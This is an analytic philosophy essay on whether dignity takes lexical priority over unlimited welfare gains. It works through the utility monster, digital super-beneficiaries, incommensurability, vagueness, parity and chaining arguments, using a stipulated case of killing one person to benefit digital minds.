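# Incommensurability and the lexical priority of dignity over welfare

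## One person's loss against unlimited gains to others

Many people believe that some acts against a person are wrong, however much good they would do. Killing a healthy stranger so that her organs can save five patients is a common example. Philosophers often explain this belief by appeal to dignity, the worth or standing of a person that is said to forbid treating her as exchangeable for other goods. Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it, and people regularly accept losses of welfare in exchange for gains. They put up with a dull job for the sake of long holidays, or vote for a tax that costs some citizens a little and helps others a good deal. Giving dignity priority over welfare means holding that no gain in welfare, however large, can justify a grave violation of a person's dignity.

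The priority of dignity over welfare is rarely tested in ordinary life, because there are only so many people, and each can live only so long and feel only so much joy. When the gains to others have no upper limit, defenders of the priority have to explain why it holds. They might say that dignity and welfare have no common measure, or that certain acts are forbidden whatever the value of their results. Or they might say that dignity ranks first and welfare only breaks ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. These claims hold up differently as the gains grow.

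### The utility monster

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argues against utilitarianism, the theory that people ought to bring about the greatest total utility, meaning happiness or welfare. He imagines "utility monsters", who gain enormously more from any sacrifice of others than those others lose. Each transfer from a human to a monster then raises the total, until the humans have nothing left to give. Nozick finds it unacceptable that everyone should end up "sacrificed in the monster's maw". Utilitarians have no obvious point at which to stop these transfers. As Essential Scholars (2022) explains, they recognise no limits on the treatment of people as such and require only that the good achieved outweigh the bad.

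Nozick, who invented the utility monster, defends side constraints, which limit what one may do to a person in pursuit of any goal. But he leaves some room for the thought that a large enough gain could override them. He asks whether one could really not inflict slight discomfort on a person to save 10,000 animals from excruciating suffering, and he allows that a constraint may not feel absolute when those spared such suffering are people.

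Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Negative Utility Monsters*, separates three objections to the utility monster: that morality asks too much of the givers, that harming some people to benefit others violates the rights of those harmed, and that a single individual should not outweigh everyone else. He answers the third with a variant, the "Negative Utility Monster", which cannot die and lives in constant agony. A resource that would relieve a human's mild suffering for a week would relieve this creature's torture for a year. If nobody yet owns the resources, it seems quite plausible that the creature should get all of them, although it is one against many.

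This is a good reply to the complaint about numbers, but it doesn't answer the complaint about rights, because nobody has a right to the pile. Chappell then asks whether people should give up what they already have, and die as a result. He grants that the utilitarian answer is much less obvious in that case, though he still thinks it defensible. The variant also shows how much reactions depend on the kind of gain. Relieving agony is urgent in a way that making comfortable people happier is not, so a test of dignity against welfare should specify which of the two is on offer.

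### Digital minds as super-beneficiaries

For a long time the utility monster was only a thought experiment used against utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that something like it could exist in software. They consider "monster" pejorative and instead use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They reserve "super-patient" for a being with greater moral status than a human, a more controversial possibility that the argument about welfare does not need. They assume that suitably designed artificial systems could be conscious and matter morally in their own right.

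Shulman and Bostrom list nine routes to superhuman welfare, some of which depend on a particular theory of what welfare is. The simplest is copying, since a digital mind can multiply as fast as someone can build and pay for the hardware. Another is speed. Electronic hardware could run a humanlike mind thousands and perhaps millions of times faster than a brain, so one calendar year might contain thousands of years of experience. Digital minds might also need fewer resources than humans. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

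The route through hedonic range, the span between the worst and best feelings a mind can have, is more speculative. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within moments, for example by staying in a fire, while no single meal or mating has as much at stake per second. Natural selection may therefore have made pains more intense than pleasures, and a designer could make pleasures equally intense or more so. Lastly, on theories that identify welfare with the satisfaction of preferences, a mind might have preferences of superhuman strength. But Shulman and Bostrom admit that the standard construction of utility defines the strength of a preference only relative to the same agent's other preferences. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a thousand leaves every choice the same, so comparing different minds requires a further assumption that puts them on a common scale.

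David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, doubts the last two routes. He suspects that every mind capable of pleasure has the same maximum intensity of pleasure, and he finds little argument for superhuman preferences beyond the remark that comparison is difficult. His more important objection concerns copying. A super-beneficiary is by definition an individual that turns resources into its own well-being more efficiently than a human can. Digital minds will be numerous, so their total welfare could be very large, but their number is not evidence that any one of them is efficient in this sense, or even that they are efficient as a group. Mathers allows that the passage on copying may simply be in the wrong part of the original paper.

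Even so, the distinction matters for dignity, because a very large total can consist of one enormous gain or a great many small ones, and the two are open to different objections. Chappell suspects that there is a ceiling on how well a single life can go. Suppose a person can either have fifty more good years for certain or toss a coin for a hundred more years or instant death. Tossing the coin seems foolish, but it would be reasonable if a hundred years were worth exactly twice as much as fifty, because the two options would then have equal expected value. This suggests that the second fifty years add less than the first. Chappell proposes that people can complete the core projects of a life within a normal span, after which more years are a minor bonus. The reluctance to toss the coin could instead come from a dislike of risk, so the example is not decisive.

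A ceiling on the value of each life would still not limit the number of lives. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Derek Parfit, who found it hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as that of the best-off human but saw that sheer numbers could produce a similar result. Someone who rejects that result has to deny that small benefits to many different beings can add up to outweigh one person's great loss. That denial doesn't help against a single being with an enormous gain. Copying can also produce many beings who each have a whole good life to gain, and neither the ceiling nor the denial is much help in that case.

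### The standard case

One schematic case, in which an agent has two options, is enough to test all of this. Under R, the agent refrains, and a certain woman and the digital minds go on as before. Under S(n), the agent commits one grave violation against her, such as killing her in a brain experiment she has not consented to, and the results give digital minds n additional units of welfare in total. One unit is the welfare in one good year of human life. The number n can be as large as one likes, and the units may all go to one mind or be divided among any number of minds. The units come from added good life, not from relief of torment.

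The case is simplest if the minds already exist. If S(n) worked by creating new ones, some philosophers would deny that anybody gained, in line with Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. Shulman and Bostrom discuss this response and point out that the complication disappears once the minds exist.

Now suppose that the violation has a price, in the sense that some finite number of units would make up for it. Let w be the welfare that the victim loses, say the fifty good years she had left, and let p be the further badness of violating her, measured in the same units. If the value of an outcome is the sum of the goods and bads in it, then

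value of S(n) − value of R = n − (w + p),

and S(n) is the better outcome as soon as n is greater than w + p.

A defender of dignity might set p at a billion good years. Then S(n) is better once n reaches 1,000,000,051. About 365 billion minds could supply that total by gaining one good day each. A single mind running a million times faster than a human brain could supply it in a little over a thousand calendar years, if its welfare keeps pace with its experience. Setting p at a trillion multiplies these figures by roughly a thousand but changes nothing else. Any finite value of p stays fixed, while n can keep rising without adding a second victim.

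The sum rests on three disputable assumptions: that the violation and the gains lie on one scale, that the violation's place on that scale is finite, and that each unit of gain adds as much as the one before it, without end. Moving from "S(n) is better" to "the agent may do it" requires a fourth. Anyone who thinks the violation is wrong at every n must reject at least one of the four, and which one they reject matters considerably.

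### Price and dignity

The classic statement that some things have no price is in Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant describes a "realm of ends", an ideal community of rational beings under laws that they give themselves, in which everything has either a price or a dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent. Skill and industry have a market price because they serve human needs, while wit and lively imagination have an affective price because they please even where they serve no need. What has dignity is above all price and "admits of no equivalent". Kant ascribes dignity to morality, and to humanity so far as it is capable of morality. By "humanity" he means rational nature, not the biological species, so a digital mind capable of morality would also have dignity. This does not undermine the standard case, however, because S(n) offers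 the digital minds more welfare, and nobody violates their dignity by refraining.

### Scales and respects of comparison

Testing the idea that some worth has no equivalent requires distinguishing cardinal from ordinal measurement. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, connects Kant's contrast with measurement. On her account, only values with a price can be measured cardinally. A cardinal scale expresses the difference between two things in a common unit. If the scale also has a meaningful zero, as a yardstick does, it supports ratios, so a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick. Fahrenheit temperatures are cardinal but lack a meaningful zero, so 20 degrees is ten degrees more than 10 but not twice as hot. An ordinal ranking has no unit and gives only the order of things, not how far apart they are.

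The sum in the standard case requires a cardinal scale because it subtracts w + p from n. An ordinal ranking, which requires no such scale, can place S(2) above S(1), S(3) above S(2), and so on without end, and still place R above all of them. It can also place R below S(1,000). Giving up the common unit therefore rules out the subtraction but doesn't settle where R belongs.

Chang adds that one option can be better than another only with respect to something, which she calls the covering consideration, just as one stick can be greater than another in length but smaller in mass. S(n) is better than R with respect to total welfare once n exceeds the victim's loss of fifty years, while R is better at every n with respect to how the agent treats the victim. Neither result is controversial. The dispute is about a more inclusive covering consideration, such as how good each outcome is, all things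 considered. To compare the options in that respect, one has to say which things count and how they bear on each other.

Chang gives an example that challenges the view that human life matters more than pleasure, whatever the respect in which they are compared. An emergency-room doctor could save more lives by working twenty hours a day, but she works sixteen and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. She does not seem to have misjudged the value of life. Her choice depends on a balance of several values, and within that balance a meal sometimes counts for more than the extra lives. The example counts against any ranking of life over pleasure that holds regardless of context. It counts much less against a ban on violating people, because the doctor fails to save someone but does not kill anyone for the sake of her meals.

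### Better outcomes and permissible acts

The doctor's case brings out a difference between two questions that discussions of dignity often run together: which of two outcomes is better, and whether an act is forbidden, permitted or required. For a utilitarian the first answer settles the second. Other theories separate them. Shulman and Bostrom observe that on many deontological theories, which assess acts by duties and rights and not only by results, giving all one's own possessions to whoever would gain most is admirable but beyond duty, and handing over other people's possessions is impermissible. Neither verdict depends on denying that the transfer would increase welfare. (They also argue that humans could lose a great deal to digital minds without any violation taking place, which is a separate worry.)

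Someone who believes in dignity can oppose S(n) in two ways. She may hold that R is the better outcome at every n. Or she may concede that S(n) becomes better at some point but maintain that it stays forbidden because the victim is inviolable, meaning that nobody may harm her in this way for the sake of a greater good. Ralf Bader takes the second kind of view further in *The dignity of humanity*. He argues that it is misleading to speak of the value of humanity at all, and that its significance lies in a status to be understood in deontological terms. On such a view, a larger p is irrelevant because dignity is not a quantity on the scale.

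Replacing the agent with an accident helps separate the question of whether an outcome is better from the question of whether anyone may bring it about. Suppose that lightning kills the woman and that, through a fluke in the power grid, the same strike gives digital minds n units. There is no act to permit or forbid, but one can still ask whether the world is better for what happened. A person may say that it is, if n is large, and still hold that nobody may kill her for the same gain. Others will say that the comparison changes if a killer replaces the lightning, because the wrong done to her makes the outcome worse. They have then counted the wrong as part of p, so the sum applies to them again unless they can explain why p has no finite size.

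## What it means to say that two values have no common measure

Anyone who thinks that no finite gain in welfare could outweigh a violation of dignity is likely to say that dignity and welfare are incommensurable. The idea comes from Greek geometry, where it had an exact meaning. Two lengths are commensurable if some unit, however short, fits a whole number of times into each. The Pythagoreans discovered that the side and the diagonal of a square have no such unit.

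The usual proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some unit fits exactly into both the side and the diagonal of a square, and let the longest such unit fit a times into the side and b times into the diagonal. Then a and b cannot both be even, because a unit twice as long would also fit. By Pythagoras's theorem b² = 2a², so b² is even, and so is b. If b = 2c, then 4c² = 2a², so a² = 2c² and a is even too. This contradicts the choice of the longest unit, so no such unit exists.

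The two lengths can still be ranked. Laying the side along the diagonal shows that the diagonal is longer. Two sides end to end are longer than one diagonal, so enough copies of the shorter length exceed the longer one, even though no unit fits a whole number of times into both. Chang points out that the real numbers provide a single scale for both lengths, on which the side measures 1 and the diagonal √2. She traces the application of incommensurability to values back to Aristotle, who thought some goods were too different to measure in a single unit such as money, though he hinted that a stipulated currency might work well enough for practical purposes.

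### How philosophers use the word

Chang counts six different ideas that philosophers of value have since called "incommensurability". In her own usage, which stays close to Aristotle's, two values are incommensurable if no cardinal scale measures both. If fairness and pleasure are incommensurable, for example, nobody can say that fairness is twenty units more valuable than pleasure. She distinguishes a weak claim, that no single unit measures all values, from a strong claim, that no two values share a unit. A defender of dignity needs a claim between these two, because the weak claim allows that dignity and welfare share a unit, and the strong claim covers pairs of values that have nothing to do with dignity.

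Joseph Raz uses a more radical definition in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains, he calls two options incommensurable only if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Suppose that oatmeal is clearly a better breakfast than cereal, but there is no unit for measuring how much better. The two are then incommensurable in Chang's sense but not in Raz's, because oatmeal is better.

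James Griffin, in *Well-Being* (1986), uses the word more widely. He includes "trumping", in which the smallest amount of one value is worth more than the largest amount of another, and a form of "discontinuity", in which enough of one value outranks any amount of another. These relations are also called strong and weak superiority. Both give a definite ranking, which Raz's cases lack. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they are even compatible with a common unit. Suppose the first unit of welfare adds half a point to the value of an outcome, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. The gains never add up to a full point, so a violation that subtracts one point outweighs any number of them.

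Some writers call values incommensurable when no single value underlies both. Beauty and pleasure would be an example if there is more to a painting's beauty than the pleasure it gives viewers. Dignity and welfare may well be distinct in this way, but distinct values can still trade off against each other.

Values are also called incommensurable when gaining one does not make up for losing the other. Someone offered a thrilling job in a distant city may lose something whether they take it or not, because exciting work does not make up for the company of friends. Chang calls such values nonsubstitutable, and Kant's remark that dignity admits of no equivalent can naturally be read this way. But an option can be better overall even if it involves a loss that nothing makes up for. It may be best, for example, to take the job and miss one's friends. Similarly, S(n) might be the better outcome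 even if no amount of welfare in other minds could make up for what the woman loses under it.

From here on, "incommensurable" is used in Chang's sense, for values that have no common unit of measurement. Two options are *unranked* if neither is better and they are not equally good. They are *incomparable* if no positive value relation holds between them, where a positive relation is how two things compare and not merely how they don't. The three traditional positive relations are better than, worse than and equally good. Chang has proposed parity as a fourth, so options on a par would be unranked but not incomparable.

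The June 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses "incommensurable" for all unranked options and sets aside cases in which options can be ranked without a unit of measurement. An earlier version reserved the word for values without a common measure and called options "incomparable" if neither seemed at least as good as the other.

Incomparability also differs from a nonsensical comparison, such as asking whether the number four is tastier than the colour blue. Weighing dignity against welfare makes sense because the standard case compares two outcomes, and it makes sense to ask how good an outcome is, even if the question turns out to have no answer.

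### Conflicts with and without an answer

The choice of meaning matters most when someone draws a practical conclusion. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (1994), in *Fake Incommensurability*, distinguishes strong from weak incommensurability, though he uses these terms differently from Chang. A conflict between strongly incommensurable considerations cannot be resolved by reason. Weakly incommensurable considerations are not weighed on one scale, but there is still a definite answer when they conflict. Trumps, side constraints and lexical orderings are all of the weak kind. A lexical ordering, for instance, settles every conflict in favour of the consideration that ranks first.

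People who call dignity incommensurable with welfare usually want the weak kind of incommensurability. They conclude from it that nobody may kill the woman. Strong incommensurability couldn't support that conclusion, because it implies that reason provides no answer to the conflict. It also favours neither value over the other. Defenders of dignity want dignity to win every time, and for that they need a rule or an ordering.

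Waldron was replying to the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who had raised the possibility of choosing a view about commensurability for its consequences rather than its truth. Lawyers might then give free speech absolute priority over economic efficiency even if they were fairly sure that the two values are of the same kind. Waldron agrees that the right procedure to build into an institution may differ from the one an archangel would follow. A hospital might likewise forbid its doctors to weigh a patient's life against benefits to others, on the ground that doctors who do so will make terrible mistakes. The ban could be wise even if dignity does not in fact take priority over welfare. In the standard case, moreover, the gain is stipulated, so there is no mistake to guard against.

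In *Incomparable Values in Adjudication*, Voyiakis describes Waldron as holding that reason can discover some orderings among plural values, such as the priority of rights over welfare. Voyiakis objects that general orderings are too crude. Suppose a son is about to leave for his weekly card game when his ailing mother calls. An ordering that puts family over leisure would have him skip the game, but he need not if there is only a small risk that she will need him. The right decision depends on how urgent her need is, how much he would give up and what alternatives there are.

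The same objection applies to "dignity over welfare" when it is stated without further detail, since a humiliating remark and a killing may both violate someone's dignity. The objection is weaker in the standard case, which specifies the act, the lack of consent and the kind of gain. But anyone who extends the verdict on S(n) to other cases has to say which of these details the verdict depends on.

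### The small-improvement argument

Whether reason ever runs out in Waldron's strong sense depends partly on whether any options are truly unranked. The best-known argument that some are uses Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Let A be the legal career, B the musical career, and A+ the legal career with a slightly higher salary. The comparison is always about how good the career would be for this person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general form of the argument:

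1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore, A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good.

The first premise excludes two of the three traditional relations, so only equality remains. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, just as anything heavier than one of two equal weights is heavier than the other. But A+ is better than A and not better than B, so A and B are not equally good.

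The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, supports a premise of this kind with a more ordinary choice, in which the change is a small loss rather than a small gain. Katie lives in Sweden and is choosing between an exciting but expensive trip to see polar bears in Churchill, Manitoba, and a cheaper beach holiday in Florida. Neither seems better overall. If the two were equally good, adding five kronor (about fifty euro cents) to the price of the Churchill trip would make Florida better, but so small a sum could make that difference only in very special circumstances. Besides, someone who had come across the more expensive Churchill trip first would have judged it neither better nor worse than Florida.

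A parallel argument about the standard case would need some number of units, say a million, at which S(n) seems neither better nor worse than R. One more good year makes S(n) slightly better, but it still doesn't seem better than R, so S(1,000,000) and R are not equally good. Someone who believes that R is better at every n cannot use this argument, because she rejects its premise that the choice is hard at some n.

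### Vagueness and ignorance

Many philosophers accept that such choices are hard but deny that the options are unranked. According to John Broome, "better than" is vague. Some men are clearly bald and some clearly are not, and for those in between it is neither true nor false that they are bald, even if we count their hairs exactly. Likewise, it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better than the musical one. Raz holds instead that it is false that law is better, false that music is better, and false that they are equally good.

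Broome's best-known argument relies on his "collapsing principle", which applies to any comparative, such as "balder" or "better". If it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then it is true that x is better than y. Imagine improving the legal career in small steps until it is clearly better than the musical one, and suppose that the careers in the middle of this series are unranked against music. Just above them we would expect borderline cases, in which it is false that music is better and indeterminate whether law is. The principle rules these out, because it implies that law is better in each of them. The unranked zone would therefore have a perfectly sharp edge. Broome finds this lack of vagueness implausible, so he rejects the idea that there is an unranked zone.

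The collapsing principle is doubtful, as Elson argues with a counterexample from Erik Carlson. Alf and Beth are equal in every respect that undoubtedly contributes to being a good philosopher, but Alf has greater rhetorical skill. It may be indeterminate whether this makes him a better philosopher than Beth, but it is definitely false that she is better than him. The collapsing principle would then imply that Alf is better, although nothing about the case seems to settle that.

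Elson therefore defends the vagueness view without the principle. Many comparisons combine several factors with no precise rate of exchange between them. A university department hiring a philosopher may stipulate that research counts for exactly one third, but that figure is often arbitrary.

Vagueness can also come from the things being counted. Suppose a country's military strength depends on how many men of military age it has, and a man of 57 is a borderline case. Country A has 20,000 more men of 57 than country B, while B has 10,000 more men of 50. If the older men count, A is ahead by 10,000, and if they don't, B is ahead by 10,000. Since both kinds of vagueness exist anyway and would produce the same hard cases, Elson concludes that anyone who posits a further phenomenon needs a reason for doing so. This argument shifts the burden of proof but doesn't show that unranked options are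 impossible.

A third view is that one of the traditional relations always holds, but people do not know which. Forrester defends a version of this view in *Epistemicism and Commensurability*, and Elson attributes a similar one to Donald Regan. Its defenders can deny the first premise of the small-improvement argument without denying the third. They would say that one of Katie's holidays is already better than the other, and that fifty cents is too little to reverse the order. This is plausible when a person lacks some relevant fact, but less plausible when they know both options well and still cannot rank them.

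If "better" is vague, it may be indeterminate for some values of n whether S(n) is better than R. If the trouble is ignorance, one of the relations holds at those values, but nobody knows which. Neither reading implies that R is the better outcome. A person who cannot tell whether a killing would be for the best has a reason to be cautious, but this falls far short of a conviction that no gain could justify the killing.

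### What a missing unit leaves open

Suppose dignity and welfare have no common unit, so that the subtraction in the standard case has no result. That alone does not rule out S(n) being better than R, only its being better by a measurable amount. S(n) may also become better than R only as n grows, just as two sides of a square are together longer than its diagonal although one side is not.

Dignity can also have priority over welfare when the two share a unit. In the example with halves and quarters of a point, the violation and the gains shared a unit, and R was still better at every n. Someone who thinks that S(n) is wrong however large the gain needs a further structure, either in the ranking of outcomes or in the rules about what people may do.

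| Structure | What it implies about S(n) and R | The question it must answer |
|---|---|---|
| No common unit | No number of good years measures the difference between them | What prevents S(n) from being better by no measurable amount? |
| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good | Does this remain true however large n becomes? |
| Incomparability | No positive value relation holds between them | Why must the agent refrain if R is not better? |
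| Lexical priority or strong superiority | R is better at every n | Does even the slightest loss of dignity, or the slightest risk of one, outweigh every gain? |
| Weak superiority | R is better at every n, provided the violation is grave enough | How grave is enough, and why does the ranking change there? |
| A limit on the total value of added welfare | The gains never add up to the badness of the violation | Why should a further good life add less because others already have one? |
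| Constraint or inviolability | S(n) may be better, but the agent may not choose it | Why is it wrong to bring about the better outcome, and is it wrong at every n? |

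## Why parity and rough equality give way to large enough gains

Someone who wants to protect dignity without claiming that it always outranks welfare might say that R and S(n) are on a par (unranked but still comparable). Parity explains why people hesitate when the gain is large. It also seems to offer the woman some protection, because one more unit of welfare does not tip the comparison against her, but n can grow by much more than one unit.

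### Parity, rough equality and imprecise equality

In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) introduces parity by comparing Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's. Each is better in some respects, and neither seems more creative overall. They don't seem equally creative either, since a slightly more creative Michelangelo would not be more creative than Mozart. Yet the two can be compared, so Chang concludes that a fourth relation, parity, may hold between them.

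Anyone who defines "incomparable" as "neither better, worse nor equally good" will find the idea of parity contradictory. Chang replies in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* with a thought experiment about two identical bowls of ice cream. A person who recognises only "better" and "worse" sees that neither bowl tastes better and concludes that nobody can compare their taste. He has overlooked equality, and people who recognise only three relations may have overlooked parity in the same way.

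James Griffin and Derek Parfit had already used "rough equality" for similar cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Parfit's example of two poets and a novelist competing for a literary prize. The first poet is neither better nor worse than the novelist. The second poet is slightly better than the first but does not seem better than the novelist, so by the small-improvement argument the first poet and the novelist are not exactly equal. Two things are roughly equal in this sense if neither is worse and something better than one need not be better than the other. This differs from the everyday sense, in which people call things roughly equal when they differ only a little or when the choice between them hardly matters. Two careers can be roughly equal in Griffin and Parfit's sense even if the choice between them shapes a person's whole life.

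Parfit later called some things "imprecisely equally good". He denied that the imprecision comes from vague concepts or ignorance, and held that someone who knew all the facts would still recognize it. Chang reads him as keeping the three traditional relations but allowing each to be precise or rough, so one thing can also be roughly better than another. Parity, by contrast, is a further relation rather than an inexact form of equality.

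Griffin's position is harder to classify, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions him both as a defender of rough equality and among those who explain hard comparisons by vagueness. The economist Mozaffar Qizilbash builds on Griffin and Parfit to develop an account in which rough equality is a distinct relation, which brings it close to parity. A defender of dignity need not choose between these views at the outset, because on all of them a small improvement can leave the comparison unchanged.

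### The chaining argument

The small-improvement argument shows at most that none of the three traditional relations holds. To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are nevertheless comparable, Chang imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad sculptor, "Talentlessi". Each is slightly worse than the one before in a single aspect of creativity. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so he and Talentlessi are comparable.

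Chang's principle is that a small change in one respect cannot make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. So Mozart is also comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, then with the next one, and eventually with Michelangelo. Since neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative, they must be related in some fourth way.

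Chang restricts the principle to comparisons that balance one respect against another, and gives an example without balancing where it fails. Suppose that nobody can weigh your welfare against mine, so one state is better than another only if it is better for at least one of us and worse for neither. In state A you have 10 units and I have 9, while in state B you have 9 and I have 10. These states are incomparable, but if you gain one unit in B, B becomes better than A. This small change makes the states comparable because a rule determines the comparison without any balancing. Someone who thinks a rule determines how dignity compares with welfare can therefore reject the chaining argument, but also gives up the usual ground for calling the two on a par.

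The best-known objection is that the argument resembles a sorites, the paradox of the heap. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to stop it from being a heap. Repeating this step often enough leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap. Wlodek Rabinowicz (2008) notes in *Value Relations* that a critic can treat Chang's series in the same way. The series may run from Talentlessi, who is clearly comparable with Mozart, through borderline cases to Michelangelo, who clearly is not.

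Chang replies that an argument can have this form and still be sound. For example, zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number always gives another, so every number in the series 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on is a natural number. She also suggests that "comparable" is not vague, because things cannot be more or less comparable in the way that men can be more or less bald, though she admits that this may not be decisive. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that this defence fails and that the argument depends illicitly on the vagueness of "comparable". He adds that Chang faces a problem whether the word is vague or precise. If it is precise, one difficulty is that an opponent can say that comparability ends at an exact point in the series, which is exactly what the principle denies.

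Chang's stronger reply is that a coin toss can settle a borderline case but not a hard comparison. Suppose Jack has to put Herbert, a borderline case of baldness, into a pile marked "bald" or one marked "not bald". He may as well toss a coin, and if Jill chooses the other pile, they don't really disagree. But if Jack and Jill disagree about whether Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo, they can argue about it, and a coin would not help. Chang also says that a coin toss can't settle whether it is morally better to keep a promise or to bring about great happiness when the two conflict.

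This is a difference between Herbert and the hard comparisons, but it may not be a difference between vagueness and parity. It could be indeterminate how much weight a promise deserves even if people have reasons to argue for one weight over another. Chang answers that all existing accounts of vagueness allow arbitrary decisions in borderline cases, so anyone who makes this suggestion must provide a new account. That seems fair, but someone might provide one.

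The start of the series also poses a problem, because Talentlessi may be worse than Mozart in every respect that matters. If so, we can rank them without balancing anything, and that gives little reason to think that balancing succeeds further up the series, where each artist is better than the other in some respects.

The standard case avoids this problem if the series starts at S(51), where the agent kills a woman who had fifty good years left and gives digital minds fifty-one, so total welfare rises by one good year. S(51) is better than R in one respect and worse in another, and most people would say it is clearly worse overall. (Those who count only total welfare would say it is better, but they too regard the options as comparable.) Each additional unit is a small change in a single respect. So if the comparison is a matter of balancing and Chang's principle is true, S(n) and R remain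 comparable however large n becomes.

### Notable and nominal examples

That leaves open whether S(n) ever becomes better. Chang has a further reason to expect that it might. She observes that people can nearly always compare an excellent ("notable") example of one value with a very poor ("nominal") example of another, such as Mozart with Talentlessi. Similarly, the happiness of achieving a worthwhile lifelong goal can contribute more to a person's well-being than the pleasure of a lukewarm cup of coffee, even if happiness and the pleasures of taste are incomparable in the abstract.

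Chang uses such pairs to argue against the idea that one value can exceed another by so much that no improvement in the lesser could overtake it. In an example she connects with the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, the value of using one's limbs, even just a little finger, might always exceed the value of eating chocolate. But if the finger would only be slightly stiff for a second, and the chocolate would be the greatest pleasure of someone's life, it is hard to believe that avoiding the stiffness would still matter more.

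A parallel case for dignity sets a nominal violation against a notable gain. Suppose someone reads one dull line of a stranger's diary without permission, and this leads to a billion good years of life. Many people who care about dignity would accept that the outcome is better. Their judgment is evidence against the view that even the slightest violation outweighs any gain in welfare.

It is much weaker evidence about S(n), where the violation is a killing. Chang's nominal examples are poor examples of their own kind, such as a bad sculptor or a lukewarm coffee. Killing a woman in an experiment is a grave violation at any n, so the standard case compares two notable examples. A critic might call one death nominal beside a large enough gain, but that would use a different standard from Chang's. Anyone who thinks that the gain eventually outweighs the killing needs a different argument.

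### The argument from unlimited gains

One such argument grants that S(n) and R are on a par at some n and then lets the gain grow:

1. When S(n) and R are on a par, a small increase in n need not make S(n) better than R.
2. A large enough increase does make S(n) better than R.
3. The number n has no upper limit.
4. Therefore, S(n) is better than R for some n.

The first premise describes what distinguishes parity from equality, and the third is part of the standard case. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which fits most of the examples in the literature. A legal career with an extra $1,000 may still be on a par with a career in philosophy, but with a large enough salary, it will be better. One version of Chang's small-improvement argument starts from a pair of this kind. If we add enough dollars to one item, it becomes better than the other, and if we take enough away, it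 becomes worse, so parity holds only within a limited range between these points.

However, the definition of parity does not require an upper end. Two options could in principle stay on a par through any number of improvements to one of them. Chang leaves open that some pairs lack one of the ends, since her argument needs only some pairs that have both. The second premise is therefore a generalisation from careers, artists and hot drinks, and a defender of dignity can say it does not extend to killing.

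The careers are also weaker support than they seem. Chang considers a lawyer whose salary rises in small steps from the median income in the United States to $515,600, the average for the country's richest one per cent of households. At some point the career may acquire a new value, such as membership of the upper class. If this is what makes law better than hang-gliding, the example does not show that more of the same good would have been enough. In the standard case, every unit is a good year of life like the one before it. (If enough good years together did create some new value, S(n) might become better for that reason, but the defender could then ask what the new value is.)

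The word "enough" can also obscure the disagreement. If a "large enough" increase means one that makes S(n) better, the second premise is trivially true, but n may never reach that point even if it grows without limit. If it means some finite number of units, an unlimited n will reach it, but the premise then implies that a finite gain in welfare can outweigh dignity. Someone who denies this will reject the premise, however much she likes the idea of parity. The argument defeats those who treat parity with dignity like parity between careers, while others still need to explain why dignity differs.

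### Parity as permission to prefer either option

Rabinowicz has a model in which such an explanation can be stated exactly. He draws on a tradition going back to the philosopher Franz Brentano, on which calling one thing better than another means that it is correct to prefer it. The philosopher Joshua Gert added a distinction between preferences that reason requires and preferences that it merely permits. Rabinowicz understands a preference as a disposition to choose, and he assumes that the person choosing is familiar with both options. He then defines the relations as follows:

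- One option is *better* than another if reason requires people to prefer it.
- Two options are *equally good* if reason requires people to be indifferent between them.
- Two options are *on a par* if reason permits people to prefer either one.
- Two options are *incomparable* if reason permits neither a preference between them nor indifference.

The model represents these relations by the set of all permissible preference orderings of the options. One option is better than another if it ranks higher in every permissible ordering. Two options are on a par if each ranks higher than the other in at least one.

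Gert's version assigns each option a range of permissible strengths of preference and counts one option as better than another only if its lowest strength exceeds the other's highest. This gives the wrong result in the standard case. Suppose the range for S(50,000) runs from 10 to 40, and one extra good year raises it very slightly. The ranges overlap almost completely, so S(50,001) would not count as better, although it involves the same killing and produces more welfare. Rabinowicz's orderings avoid this problem because each can rank S(50,001) above S(50,000) while placing R differently from one another. Chang also argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that ranges of value cannot represent parity.

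Suppose each permissible ordering has an exchange rate r, the number of units that would exactly make up for the violation, including the woman's own lost years. An ordering with rate r ranks S(n) above R if n is greater than r, and below R if n is smaller. Let the permissible rates range from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

At n = 100, every permissible ordering ranks R above S(n), so R is better. At n = 50,000, a person with a rate of 10,000 prefers S(n) and a person with a rate of 500,000 prefers R. Both preferences are permissible, so the options are on a par. Adding one more unit does not change this, consistent with the first premise of the argument. At n = 2,000,000, every permissible ordering ranks S(n) above R, so S(n) is better. The second premise is true here because there is a highest permissible rate.

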